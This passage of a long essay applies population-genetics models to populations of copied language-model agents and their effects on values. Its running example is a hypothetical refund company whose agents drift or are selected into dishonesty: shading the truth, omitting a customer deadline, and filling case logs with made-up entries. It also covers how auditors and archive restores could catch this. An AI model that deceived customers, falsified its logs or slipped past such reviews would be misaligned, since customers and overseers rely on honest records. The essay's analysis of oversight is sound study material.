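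An incomplete record can also hide selection. In one constructed example, the full series gave a p-value of 0.02, but neither the beginning nor the end alone was enough to reject drift. If selection favours one form and later its rival, the test will fail to reject drift over the whole period. The refund company would have this problem if it rewarded speed one month and thoroughness the next, and an auditor who saw only monthly totals might conclude that there was no selection.

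Newer methods deal with some of these weaknesses. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) estimates the strength of selection and the effective population size together, using a better approximation for variants that are very rare or very common. The method could also date Spanish spelling reforms from records of how people spelled the words, so it might reveal when a company changed its rule for copying agents. *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) allows for changes in population size by comparing the gene of interest with unrelated reference genes. An operator could do much the same by giving each agent a meaningless tag that its copies inherit. If the shares of all the tags suddenly became erratic, the population had probably been through a bottleneck.

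None of these tests alone can separate selection from mutation bias, because they look for a steady push in one direction, which either can produce. An operator who logs every replacement can separate them better than a biologist with a series of samples, because the log is enough to calculate both terms of the Price equation.

Time-series tests are also poorly suited to small caps. The frequency increment test needs at least three observations and works badly when a variant's frequency is close to 0% or 100%. In simulations with 10,000 individuals, Feder and colleagues found that the test had substantial power when Ns was above about 10, but not when selection was so strong that the variant took over between samples. Among ten agents, most variants disappear or take over too quickly to provide enough useful observations for the test.

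Repeated measurements or separate populations can make up for short records. Feder and colleagues applied their test to hundreds of yeast populations after 500 generations of evolution. Each measurement had only two observations, but they measured each population at least three times and pooled the results. The test detected adaptation in about a third of the populations that had repeatedly shrunk to around 1000 cells, and in nearly all of those that had stayed above 5000. Experiments with populations of language-model agents are cheap to repeat. A ten-generation run of the Donor Game cost Vallinder and Hughes about $10 with their most expensive model.

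Suppose the refund company sets up 20 separate groups of ten agents, five of them copies of the variant, and runs each group until one type has taken over. Drift alone would give the same winner in 15 or more groups only about 4% of the time. If the company copies the variant twice as readily as the ordinary agents, then by the Moran formula the variant would win in 97% of groups, and 20 groups would be more than enough to detect the selection. With a 5% advantage, the variant would win in only 56% of groups, compared with 50% under drift alone, so the company would need more than 500 groups for an 80% chance of detecting the selection.

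## Chance and bias among agents that learn from one another

Values can also spread without anyone copying or removing an agent. Suppose the ten refund agents read one another's case notes and treat them as evidence of how the company does things. A habit can then pass from one agent to another. No rule about copying would stop this, but a copy cap still affects it, because it limits how many agents learn from each other.

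Chance and bias compete in a group of agents that learn from one another, much as drift and selection do when an operator replaces agents. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* models this competition and derives the group size at which bias starts to outweigh chance.

### How sampling noise turns into agreement

Suppose customers have a little-known deadline for appealing against a refused refund. The agents have no settled habit of mentioning it, so in the model each starts with a 50% chance of doing so. At each step, one randomly chosen agent (the speaker) writes a note and another (the listener) reads it. The listener's chance then moves towards 100% if the note mentions the deadline, or towards 0% if it doesn't. The fraction of the distance it moves is the *adaptation rate*, α. With α at 0.5, a note that mentions the deadline raises the listener's chance from 50% to 75%, and one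 that omits it lowers it to 25%.

If listeners could read the speaker's probability directly, all ten agents would stay at 50%. But a note shows only what the speaker did in one case. It is as likely to move the listener one way as the other, so the group's average moves with no tendency to rise or fall. An agent that reaches 75% then writes more notes that mention the deadline, and others take these as further evidence. The movement slows only near 0% or 100%, where nearly every note is the same. The agents can end up agreeing on a practice that none of them preferred at the start, which the paper calls *memetic drift*.

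If listeners copy exactly what they read (α = 1), the model becomes a copying process like the neutral Moran process, and each option's chance of winning equals its average probability at the start. For lower values of α, there is no proof that the group reaches full agreement, although simulated groups tend to. The number of interactions needed to reach agreement grows roughly with the square of the group size, so each agent in a group of 1000 needs about a hundred times as many interactions as one in a group of ten.

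Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 broadly fitted these predictions. The agents named an arbitrary object, choosing among three made-up five-letter labels. They remembered the last ten labels they had heard and gained nothing by agreeing. In both models, the early movement towards agreement weakened roughly as 1/N², where N is the number of agents, and the number of interactions before agreement grew roughly as N². But each group size had only five runs, and the timings excluded runs in which the agents had not agreed by the end, which may make the larger groups look faster than they were.

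### When a slight bias decides the outcome

Now suppose the agents lean very slightly towards omitting the deadline. In the model, a bias of size h multiplies the odds of the favoured option by e^h each time an agent speaks. With h at 0.01, an otherwise undecided agent omits the deadline from 50.25% of its notes instead of 50%. If the group starts undecided, the chance that the favoured option wins is about

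1/(1 + exp(−mNh/α))

Here m is the number of independent samples in each message, which is 1 if the listener reads a single note. Bias starts to outweigh chance when mNh/α is about 1, which happens at around α/(m|h|) agents, where |h| is the size of the bias in either direction. With α = 0.5, m = 1 and h = 0.01, this is 50 agents.

| Number of agents | Chance that the favoured option wins |
|---|---|
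| 10 | 55% |
| 50 | 73% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 1000 | practically 100% |

The Moran process gives the same kind of curve for a variant that starts with half the population, whose chance of fixation is 1/(1 + r^(−N/2)). By this comparison, a lean of a quarter of a percentage point in what agents write has as much effect as a 4% advantage in how often an operator copies them. The formula for learning agents is least accurate when they adapt quickly, because it assumes that their leanings stay close together. When α is 0.5, their leanings spread out considerably, and allowing for this moves the crossover from 50 agents to about 100.

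Slower adaptation or more reading can make up for a small group. By the formula, ten agents with an adaptation rate of 0.1 are as likely to follow the bias as 50 with a rate of 0.5. So are ten agents with a rate of 0.5 that read five independent notes at a time. A company with a tight cap could therefore reduce the role of chance by having its agents read many cases before they change a habit. In groups of four GPT-4o agents, the early drift did weaken roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labels a speaker sent at a time, from one to four.

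The clearest demonstration of the crossover used only GPT-4o agents, which called an object either "Dog" or "Cat". The winner varied from run to run among eight agents, but "Cat" won consistently among 800. Since small groups also end in agreement, someone who watched a single run of eight agents could easily have mistaken luck for a preference. In *Cognitive Cells*, a framework for studying groups of small language models, Ferreira (2026) similarly describes the conclusions of groups dominated by chance as confident but amounting to noise.

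### Group size and word choice in four models

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game that rewards agreement. Randomly paired agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five meetings and aim to maximise their own points, but are not told that they belong to a group. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of stereotype-sensitive words, such as "man" and "woman".

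Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated large groups instead. With two words and five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured how likely each model was to pick each word given each memory, and used those probabilities in the simulations. The results were close to those from live agents in the three cases they compared.

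Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but across four increasing group sizes, groups settled on "African" in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs.

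Groups can also reverse their members' preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay". This is possible because an agent's individual preference is its first choice, made with an empty memory, while its later choices depend on what it remembers. For example, it might give up one word more readily than the other after a mismatch. According to Flint and colleagues, small groups agree quickly on whichever word gets an early lead, so the result tends to follow the agents' first choices. In large groups, an early lead is rarely big enough to decide the result, which depends instead on how the agents respond to mixed experience. Testing one agent alone is therefore a better guide to a small group than to a large one.

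The size of a group affects both how predictable its values are and how widely a hidden bias spreads. Suppose 100 companies each run ten refund agents with the slight bias against mentioning the deadline. By the formula, the agents would end up omitting it at about 55 companies and mentioning it at 45. With 1000 agents per company, they would omit it at practically all 100. The larger groups would be easier to test, because one trial would predict the rest, but an unnoticed bias would affect nearly every company.

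Adding more copies of the same model doesn't cancel a bias they share. Ferreira compares this to averaging readings from many voltmeters made in one factory, which removes random errors but not a shared calibration fault. When agents vote and their errors have a correlation of ρ, N agents are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, 1000 agents are equivalent to about ten.

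However, large groups of Llama agents never settled on either "old" or "young", or on either "less" or "more". *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which agents could settle an arbitrary choice only below a critical group size, which depended on the model.

Large populations can settle predictably on different words depending on which agents can interact. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested networks of 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents based on the same four models. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs, one of which was "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other,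 "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

Naming games can also make agents look better at reaching agreement than they are. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that groups of 24 agents agreed largely because they shared a preference among the ten available names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models. Flint and colleagues' study and the tests with made-up labels both used random orders, so this flaw doesn't explain their results.

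### Conformity that holds a group against its own leaning

Political and ethical opinions are closer to values than words are. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and said which of the two it supported. It had no memory, even of its own earlier answer. The chance that it supported the first opinion closely followed

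1/(1 + exp(−2c(M + b)))

where M is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, b is the agent's own bias towards the first, and c is how strongly it follows the majority. If c is above 1 and the bias is small enough, a group can remain for a long time on the side its members would not have chosen from an even split.

Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" whenever the group started evenly divided. If 70% of the agents started on the other side, some runs went each way, and if 90% did, nearly all runs ended there. The same model always came back to renewable energy over fossil fuels. More than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma agents on the less favoured side, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

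De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" to mean that such a group has departed from its own usual leaning. That leaning need not be what developers intended or what most people would endorse. Conformity could also keep a group honest when its members lean slightly towards dishonesty.

The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a cap. Agents with c = 2 and b = 0.1 choose the favoured opinion 60% of the time in an evenly split group but only 3% of the time when everyone else opposes it. If each agent answers about once a round, a group of ten that starts unanimously opposed would take about 80 rounds on average to reach a majority for the favoured opinion, while a group of 50 would take about 45,000. The smaller group changes sooner because a few unlikely answers can shift its majority. It also loses the favoured opinion more easily. A group of ten that unanimously holds it would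 swing to a majority against it after about 2,000 rounds.

This calculation assumes that agents behave the same way in groups of any size. De Marzo and colleagues tested that assumption with agents from three models, which they showed lists for groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, using three opinion pairs. As group size increased, agents followed the majority about as strongly or more strongly, while their own bias tended to weaken. Real groups of 500 may therefore be even harder to dislodge than the formula suggests, though the researchers measured only single responses at these sizes and didn't test groups smaller than 20. Larger models also tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, which suggests that today's stronger models might conform more than those in the study.

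How predictable a large group is therefore depends on how it starts. If it starts evenly divided, it will probably follow its members' bias, but if it inherits a majority, it may keep that majority's practice instead. Suppose ten refund agents drift into omitting the deadline, and the company then raises its cap and adds 990 agents that learn from them. The group of 1,000 could keep omitting the deadline, even though the omission began by chance.

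A few stubborn agents, which never change their minds, can also shift a group's consensus. De Marzo and colleagues found that for some opinion pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of a group of 50 could switch the group's opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. In a population capped at ten, a single stubborn agent is at least a tenth of the group. In Passaro and colleagues' most unequal network, which had 10,000 agents, the median share needed to overturn an established word was 3% when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions and 16% when they were placed at random.

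### How far words can stand in for values

In a naming game, one word is as good as another, and only a slight bias pulls an agent back to its earlier word after it switches. But developers train models to hold some values firmly, so another agent's example may affect those values only briefly.

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how far agents' expressed values move with those of their peers. They showed each agent five other agents' answers to questions about 56 values, then scored the agent's own answers from 0 to 10. A one-point change in the peers' average score moved the agent's score by an average of 0.32 points with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 with GPT-4o and 0.61 with Gemma 3 27B. In the model they studied most closely, Qwen3-8B, values concerned with the welfare of others moved least.

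Such partial responses can make a change fade as it passes from agent to agent. The experiment tracked three values, for which the response was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.98 points. If each pass multiplied the change by the same factor, three passes would leave 2% of the original change for the first value and 94% for the last. In the experiment, the change in the least responsive value faded within a few rounds, while the change in the most responsive one persisted. Memetic drift seems plausible for highly responsive values, but on weakly responsive ones agents would keep returning to the model's default before chance changes could accumulate.

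Longer conversations also suggest that defaults matter more than what agents learn from each other. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people values from an international survey and ran about 3,900 conversations between these agents on each of three models. The agents kept summaries of their earlier discussions. On the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% to 6.4% of them changed their expressed values during the conversations, but more than half had not clearly expressed their assigned values even at the start.

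The mix of values still shifted in the same direction in all three models. The researchers assigned 10% of the agents a combination of traditional values and a strong concern for security. By the end, 18% of agents expressed that combination with GPT-4o, 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% with Gemma 4 E4B. Since so few agents changed during their conversations, most of this shift probably came from the models' own tendencies. A cap would do little about the shift, because it would appear in a group of any size.

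Word games are therefore a reasonable guide to practices where training has left a model with little preference, such as whether to mention an obscure deadline, but a poor guide to values it holds firmly. Neither kind of experiment tested whether agents acted on what they said. The agents' weights also stayed the same throughout, so whatever they learned was in their memories. If the refund company restarted all ten agents with blank memories, it would erase the practice they had settled on. Replacing them one at a time probably wouldn't, because each newcomer would learn from nine agents that already followed it.

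## Long-run effects of a cap on values that selection opposes or protects

If a dishonest variant takes over a group of ten refund agents by chance, an honest variant can later take over the same way, as long as heritable changes keep arising in both directions. Over a long enough period, the useful measure is the share of time the group spends with its intended values.

Suppose each of N agents has either the intended values, A, or the changed values, B. If mutations are rare, nearly all the agents have the same values at any given time, and the group switches when a new variant takes over. Let u be the chance that a copy of an A agent comes out as B, v the chance of the reverse change, r the fitness of B relative to A, and f(r) the chance that a single variant with relative fitness r takes over the group. A group of A agents switches to B at a rate of Nu × f(r) per generation, and a group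 of B agents switches back at Nv × f(1/r).

Between any two switches to B there must be a switch back, so in the long run the two kinds of switch are equally common:

(time in A) × Nu × f(r) = (time in B) × Nv × f(1/r)

Since f(r)/f(1/r) is r^(N−1) in the Moran process, this gives

(time in B)/(time in A) = (u/v) × r^(N−1)

The exponent is N − 1 because either type, starting from one copy, needs a net gain of N − 1 copies to take over. Each copy of that net gain multiplies B's chances relative to A's by r.

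This is the two-state case of a result that *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) derives for any number of states. The long-run probability of a state is proportional to its probability under mutation alone multiplied by its fitness raised to the power N − 1. This formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for the chance of finding a molecule in a state with a given energy. The negative logarithm of fitness corresponds to energy, and 1/(N − 1) corresponds to temperature. A cold system stays close to its lowest energy, but a hot one moves through all its states and so is usually in whichever kind of state is most numerous. A small population behaves like a hot system, visiting states that selection disfavours almost as readily as the others.

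### When selection favours or opposes the intended values

Suppose changes away from the intended values are ten times as likely as changes back. A mutation bias in training or memory updates could cause this. The formula gives the same ten-to-one ratio if an agent's values can be wrong in ten ways and right in only one, and each change between right and wrong is equally likely.

| Which values the company's copying favours | Time with intended values, N = 10 | Time with intended values, N = 100 | Loss rate per generation, N = 10 | Loss rate per generation, N = 100 |
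|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values, by 5% | 6% | under 0.1% | 1.2u | 4.8u |
| Neither | 9% | 9% | u | u |
| Intended values, by 5% | 13% | 93% | 0.8u | 0.04u |

Whether a small cap helps depends on whether selection opposes or favors the intended values. The first row might describe a company that copies agents for closing cases quickly, when slightly distorting the truth closes them faster. A cap of ten helps here, but the agents still have their intended values only 6% of the time. In the last row, oversight makes honest agents slightly more likely to be copied. That would keep 100 agents honest most of the time, but it has little effect with ten.

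How much a tight cap helps or hurts depends on the mutation bias. If changes toward the intended values were ten times as common as changes away from them, cutting the population from 100 to 10 would raise the share of time it holds those values from 7% to 87% when selection opposes them, and lower it only from 99.9% to 94% when selection protects them. A tight cap makes the outcome follow the mutation bias, so it looks attractive to an operator who trusts how the agents change more than how it chooses which to copy.

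If selection favors the intended values, an operator could raise the cap. With a 5% advantage for those values and a ten-to-one bias against them, they hold half the time at a cap of about 48 agents and 95% of the time at about 109. The operator could also strengthen selection. At a cap of ten with the same bias, honest agents would need a 29% advantage to hold half the time and a 79% advantage to hold 95% of the time.

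### How long the long run takes

The shares of time describe a long-run balance, which the population may take longer to reach than the agents are in use. Suppose one copy in 100,000 changes away from the intended values, and the company replaces each agent about once an hour. If selection protects the intended values, ten agents keep them for about 14 years on average, and 100 agents keep them for about 300 years. If selection opposes them, ten agents keep them for about nine years on average, and 100 agents for a little over two.

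A company that rebuilt its whole fleet from the original every six months would rarely get near the long-run balance. If selection favors the intended values, a fleet of ten agents would lose them before the next rebuild about 3% of the time, and a fleet of 100 about 0.2% of the time. If selection opposes them, the figures are 5% and 19%. But at one change per thousand copies, ten agents lose even the values that selection protects after about 52 days, and the long-run shares become relevant within a few months.

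Sella and Hirsh also found that at the long-run balance, takeovers by favoured variants are exactly as common as takeovers by disfavoured ones. This contradicted what they called a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory. In the two-state example, the rates are equal because the group has to switch back before it can switch again. An auditor counting takeovers over many years would therefore find as many losses of honesty as returns to it, even among 100 agents under good oversight. Selection would show up in how long each state lasts. With the ten-to-one bias, an honest period among those 100 agents lasts about 12 times as long as a dishonest one.

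### When the exponent is not N − 1

*A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) gives an exponent of about 2(N − 1) for Wright's model, where a company replaces all its agents at once. The paper reports that this is a good approximation even when one type is ten times as fit as the other. If the population size fluctuates quickly, N becomes the harmonic mean of the sizes.

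The pattern of replacement can matter much more than the number of agents. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (Sharma, Das and colleagues, 2025) studies the star network. If a member of a large star is copied first and the copy then replaces a neighbour, the exponent is about 2N − 2, so selection is about twice as effective as in an unstructured population. If a member is removed first and a copy of a neighbour fills the gap, the exponent is about 2, whatever the population size. A company that replaced agents in this second way on a star network could run thousands of them, give honesty a 5% advantage, and still have honest agents only about 10% of the time under the ten-to-one bias.

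Sharma and colleagues also found networks that make every new mutant more likely to take over, including useful ones, and most of these networks ended up with lower average fitness. Nearly all mutations are harmful near the top of the fitness range, so rejecting bad mutations matters more there than spreading good ones. An operator who judged a replacement scheme by how quickly it spread improvements could easily pick one that lowers average fitness.

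*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, a 2022 paper, points out that population size can be treated as inverse temperature only while the environment stays fixed. A company that changed its copying rule every month would keep shifting the balance before its agents reached it.

### Habits that are too small for selection to keep

Honesty in a refund agent probably consists of many small habits, such as rereading a customer's first message or mentioning an exception to a rule. Each habit might make only a slight difference to how often the company copies the agent. Selection can improve a trait until the next refinement gives an advantage of only about 1/N. Beyond that point, chance removes refinements about as often as selection adds them. The biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the *drift barrier*.

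Suppose there are 100 such habits, each of which makes the company 1% more likely to copy an agent that has it and is ten times as easy to lose as to regain. If mutations are rare and the advantages multiply, the Sella–Hirsh formula applies to each habit separately. A population of ten agents would then have about ten of the habits at any time, barely more than the nine it would have without selection. A population of 100 would have about 21, and a population of 1000 would have nearly all of them.

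The barrier also limits unwanted traits. If skill at misleading customers consisted of 100 small tricks, each with a 1% advantage, a population of ten agents would also be poor at accumulating them. It would more readily acquire a single trick with a large advantage.

Some of the biological evidence for the barrier comes from experiments described in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter. Researchers keep a line of organisms going from just one or two individuals per generation. Selection in such lines can't act on mutations that change fitness by less than about 25%, and growth rates slowly fall. Most of the mutations seem to change fitness by less than 1%, almost always for the worse. Under these conditions, a small population should do worse than a large one. It is an open question whether changes in AI agents are similarly small and one-sided.

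Mutation rates fit the barrier as well, because a lower mutation rate is itself a refinement. *Wanted*, a 2026 article on biological noise, reports that population size accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates across cellular life. It adds that the prediction can fail in a population far from its optimum, where some random variation is useful and selection can favour more of it if the population is large enough. For AI agents, engineers decide how accurately to copy the weights, but an agent's restraint in rewriting its own memory could be heritable. If careless rewriting only slightly reduced an agent's fitness, a population of ten might lose that restraint, and u would rise.

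The barrier has a milder effect when there is no mutation bias. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, simulated traits with an ideal intermediate value. When mutations were equally likely in both directions and the ideal was in the middle of the trait's possible range, populations of every size averaged at the ideal, but small ones wandered further from it. Over much of the range they studied, a population a hundredth of the size would typically be ten times as far from the ideal. With biased mutations, the average itself shifted away from the ideal.

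Population size alone can therefore make populations differ. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) argues that biologists shouldn't assume two species with different traits have faced different selection pressures. Likewise, two refund companies with identical copying rules could end up behaving quite differently if one has ten agents and the other has 1000.

### Muller's ratchet

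In the cases so far, a lost habit could come back. But if a set of values depends on many details of an agent's weights and memory, an exact reversal of a change may be unlikely enough to ignore. *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime* (2023) quotes the geneticist Hermann Muller, who wrote in 1964 that species without recombination are subject to "an irreversible ratchet mechanism". Offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes acquire a new one. If chance removes all the members of the population with the fewest harmful mutations, nothing can recreate them, and biologists say that the ratchet has clicked.

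"Harmful" here means only that a change makes the company less likely to copy the agent. The ratchet therefore wears away honesty if the company favours honest agents when copying, or the skills that make dishonesty effective if it favours dishonest ones.

*How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007) traces the first mathematical model of the ratchet to Haigh in 1978. In this model, each copy acquires U new harmful changes on average, and each change multiplies fitness by 1 − s, so s is now the fraction of fitness lost to each change. In a very large population, the number of harmful changes per agent settles into a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events.

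Its mean follows from a balance. A fraction exp(−U) of an unharmed agent's copies are also unharmed. For the unharmed group to keep its share of the population, its members must have more copies than average by a factor of exp(U), so the average fitness must be exp(−U) of theirs. With a Poisson mean of m, average fitness is exp(−sm), so m = U/s. The share of agents with no harmful changes is then exp(−U/s), and their expected number is

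N × exp(−U/s)

If U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, the average agent has five harmful changes, and about 7 out of 1000 agents have none. In a population of 20, the formula gives an average of 0.13 such agents, so usually no agent still has the original values. A smaller s makes the problem worse, because selection takes longer to remove each change.

Even a population of 1000 agents isn't safe, since its unharmed group of seven can easily die out by chance. There is still no exact formula for how often the ratchet clicks. Using the Moran process, Metzger and Eule (2013) explain in *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* that clicks become exponentially rare only when the size of the unharmed group multiplied by s is well above 1. With these rates, the product reaches 1 at about 7,400 agents. By a rule of thumb from Etheridge and colleagues, clicks become very rare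 at about 220,000 agents.

Ten agents would collect harmful changes almost as fast as neutral ones, at nearly one every ten generations. After 50 generations, or about two days of hourly replacement, each would have as many harmful changes as the average member of a very large population. The large population would stay at that level, while the ten agents would keep getting worse. In nature, a population like this may shrink and die out, as Wright predicted for populations that stay small. A company that fills every vacancy would still have ten agents, so it could not detect the decline by counting them.

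The decline can slow by itself if the number of possible losses is limited. *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* models a limited number of sites where harmful mutations can occur. Each mutation leaves one fewer site to mutate, so the ratchet turns quickly at first and may then almost stop. Suppose an agent has 50 safeguards and each has a 0.002 chance of being lost per copy, so U is again 0.1. Once 30 are gone, U has fallen to 0.04. In a population of 1000, about 135 agents would then have lost no more than those 30, compared with about three in a population of 20. The larger population would now lose safeguards slowly, while the smaller one would continue to lose them quickly.

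### Restoring an archived version

If the company saved an agent before the ratchet clicked, it can restore that exact agent. Asexual organisms mostly lack this remedy. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* describes the closest equivalent in biology. Some microbes take up DNA from dead cells, and in simulations this stopped mutations from accumulating if it happened often enough, even though the dead cells' DNA had more harmful mutations on average than that of the living. Smaller populations needed to take up DNA more often. A company can do better than microbes because it can choose which version to restore.

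Restoration has a large effect even when it is slow. With ten agents, one change away from the intended values per thousand copies, and the ten-to-one bias, the agents have their intended values 13% of the time without restoration when selection protects those values, and 6% when it opposes them. If reviewers find and reverse each takeover after 100 generations on average, or about four days, these figures rise to 93% and 89%. Competent review would therefore help ten agents with protected values as much as raising the cap to 100.

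The reviewers first have to notice the change, which is harder in a small population in one respect, because ten agents usually change together. The reviewers therefore can't just compare the agents with one another, and need to run the current agents and an archived one through the same tests. They would need about 3,800 test cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in truth-shading from 2% of cases to 3%. They also need to know which archived version predates the change and be confident that nobody has altered the archive.

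A company could avoid having to detect harmful changes by restoring the original on a fixed schedule. With U at 0.1, restoring it every ten generations would keep the average number of harmful changes per agent below one. But the company would also lose everything useful the agents had learned. To keep the useful changes, it would have to copy them into the archived version, which would require telling them apart from the harmful ones.

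### Reaching new values through a worse state

A trait that is a handicap alone can be an advantage when combined with another. Suppose a refund agent starts telling customers when it is unsure of a rule. Customers rate it lower, and the company copies it 5% less often than the original agents. If it also learns to find the answer and write back within the hour, customers prefer it to the original agents, and the company copies it 5% more often than them. Harmful traits can combine in the same way. An agent that leaves embarrassing details out of its case log looks careless, but if it also fills the gaps with plausible entries, it looks better than honest agents.

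Biologists call the disfavoured state in between a *fitness valley*. A small population can cross it when the first change takes over by chance and the second then spreads. In a large population, the first change almost never takes over, but a few agents may have it at any time, and one of them may acquire the second change before they disappear. *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (2018) credits the idea of this second route to Gillespie and the name *stochastic tunnelling* to Iwasa and colleagues. Tunnelling gets faster as the population grows, because there are more chances for an agent to acquire both changes.

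If each change has a chance of one in 10,000 per copy, in either direction, the Moran process gives these approximate crossing times:

| Number of agents | Average generations to cross | Time with hourly replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 160 | 575,000 | 66 years |
| 1000 | 105,000 | 12 years |

A population of about 160 is the slowest, because it is too large for the first change to take over easily and too small for tunnelling to happen often. Populations above about 3,500 agents are faster than a population of ten. That threshold depends on the mutation rate, because tunnelling needs two changes in quick succession. At one change per thousand copies, the threshold falls to about 350.

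Two successive changes don't necessarily leave a small population better off than it started. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) notes that in tunnelling, the second change has to more than make up for the fitness lost in the first. If the first change has already taken over, the second only has to improve on that. Ten agents could therefore lose a good habit, partly compensate for the loss, and settle into conduct that the company likes less than their original conduct.

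Small populations also don't stay in any state for long. In the three-state example, the Sella–Hirsh formula predicts that a population of ten agents spends 49% of its time in the best state for copying, 31% in the original state, and 20% in the valley. A population of 1000 takes longer to reach the best state but then almost never leaves it. If agents in that state falsify their logs, the larger population is more dangerous in the long run, even though the smaller one would probably falsify its logs first.

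An easier improvement can keep a population from crossing a valley to a larger one. In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Ochs and Desai (2015) modelled a population that can either take an immediate improvement or cross a valley to a larger one, where each choice rules out the other. Populations of intermediate size were the "greediest", meaning the most likely to take the immediate improvement. Suppose the immediate improvement is a 5% gain, the one across the valley is a gain of about 10%, and the first step into the valley is still a 5% loss. At one change per 10,000 copies, ten agents would cross the valley about 28% of the time, and 100 agents only about 1%. Crossing becomes more likely again in very large populations because they produce many double mutants.

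Wright thought the best arrangement was a large population divided into small groups. In his *shifting balance* theory, chance carries some groups across valleys, and the successful ones then spread their genes to the rest. Biologists have argued about the theory's importance for nearly a century. Bitbol and Schwab (2013), in *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, studied a simple version with equal groups that occasionally exchange members. Division sped up crossing considerably, but only if the groups were small enough for the first change to take over by chance. Members also had to move between groups rarely enough for each group to explore on its own, yet often enough for the winning combination to spread. In experiments, divided populations have adapted faster in some cases but not in others.

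The way a regulator defines a cap matters because a limit of ten agents per company could speed up the discovery and spread of a complicated form of dishonesty, even though it would weaken selection inside each company. If 100 companies each run ten refund agents and never copy from one another, each company takes about 30,000 generations on average to cross the valley in the example. The fastest of the 100 would cross it in about 1,200 generations, or 50 days, while a single fleet of 1000 agents would need about 12 years. If companies occasionally copied agents from successful rivals, the new combination could then spread through the industry.

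## Capped populations in living tissue, captive breeding and digital organisms

The long-run effects of a cap described so far are mostly predictions from formulas, because the experiments with language-model agents were too short to show them. Researchers have followed other populations of fixed size for much longer. These include the tiny groups of stem cells that renew the gut lining, fruit flies that conservation geneticists kept at set population sizes for 50 generations, and self-copying computer programs that have run for hundreds of thousands of generations.

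### Stem cells in the gut

The lining of the small intestine contains tiny pits called crypts. In a mouse, each crypt has about 16 stem cells at the bottom, wedged between supporting cells called Paneth cells. *Biased competition between Lgr5 intestinal stem cells driven by oncogenic mutation* (Snippert, Schepers and colleagues, 2013) explains that a stem cell pushed out of contact with the Paneth cells stops being a stem cell. When one stem cell divides and both daughters stay in place, another has to leave. The limited space therefore acts as a copy cap.

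This arrangement would produce no drift if every stem cell division gave one stem cell and one ordinary cell, because no line of descent would grow or shrink. Lopez-Garcia, Klein and colleagues (2010), in *Intestinal stem cell replacement follows a pattern of neutral drift*, tested how replacement works by switching on a heritable label in stem cells and measuring the size of the labelled families. The sizes matched a model in which a neighbour divides to replace each lost stem cell, and all stem cells are equally likely to be lost or to replace another. Families grew and shrank at random until they filled the crypt or disappeared. *Intestinal crypt homeostasis results from neutral competition* (2010) reports the same conclusion from separate tracing data, and *Microenvironmental control of stem cell fate in intestinal homeostasis and disease* describes similar drift in the human colon.

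Here too, the head count overstates the population. Kozar, Morrissey and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous clonal labeling reveals small numbers of functional stem cells*, estimated that only five to seven stem cells maintain each crypt over the long term. One reason is that cells at the edge of the group are more likely to be pushed out than cells in the middle. *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* models the crypt as a ring of five cells, in which a neighbour replaces each cell about once every ten days. At that rate, when a neutral cell's descendants take over the crypt, the takeover lasts about 40 days on average.

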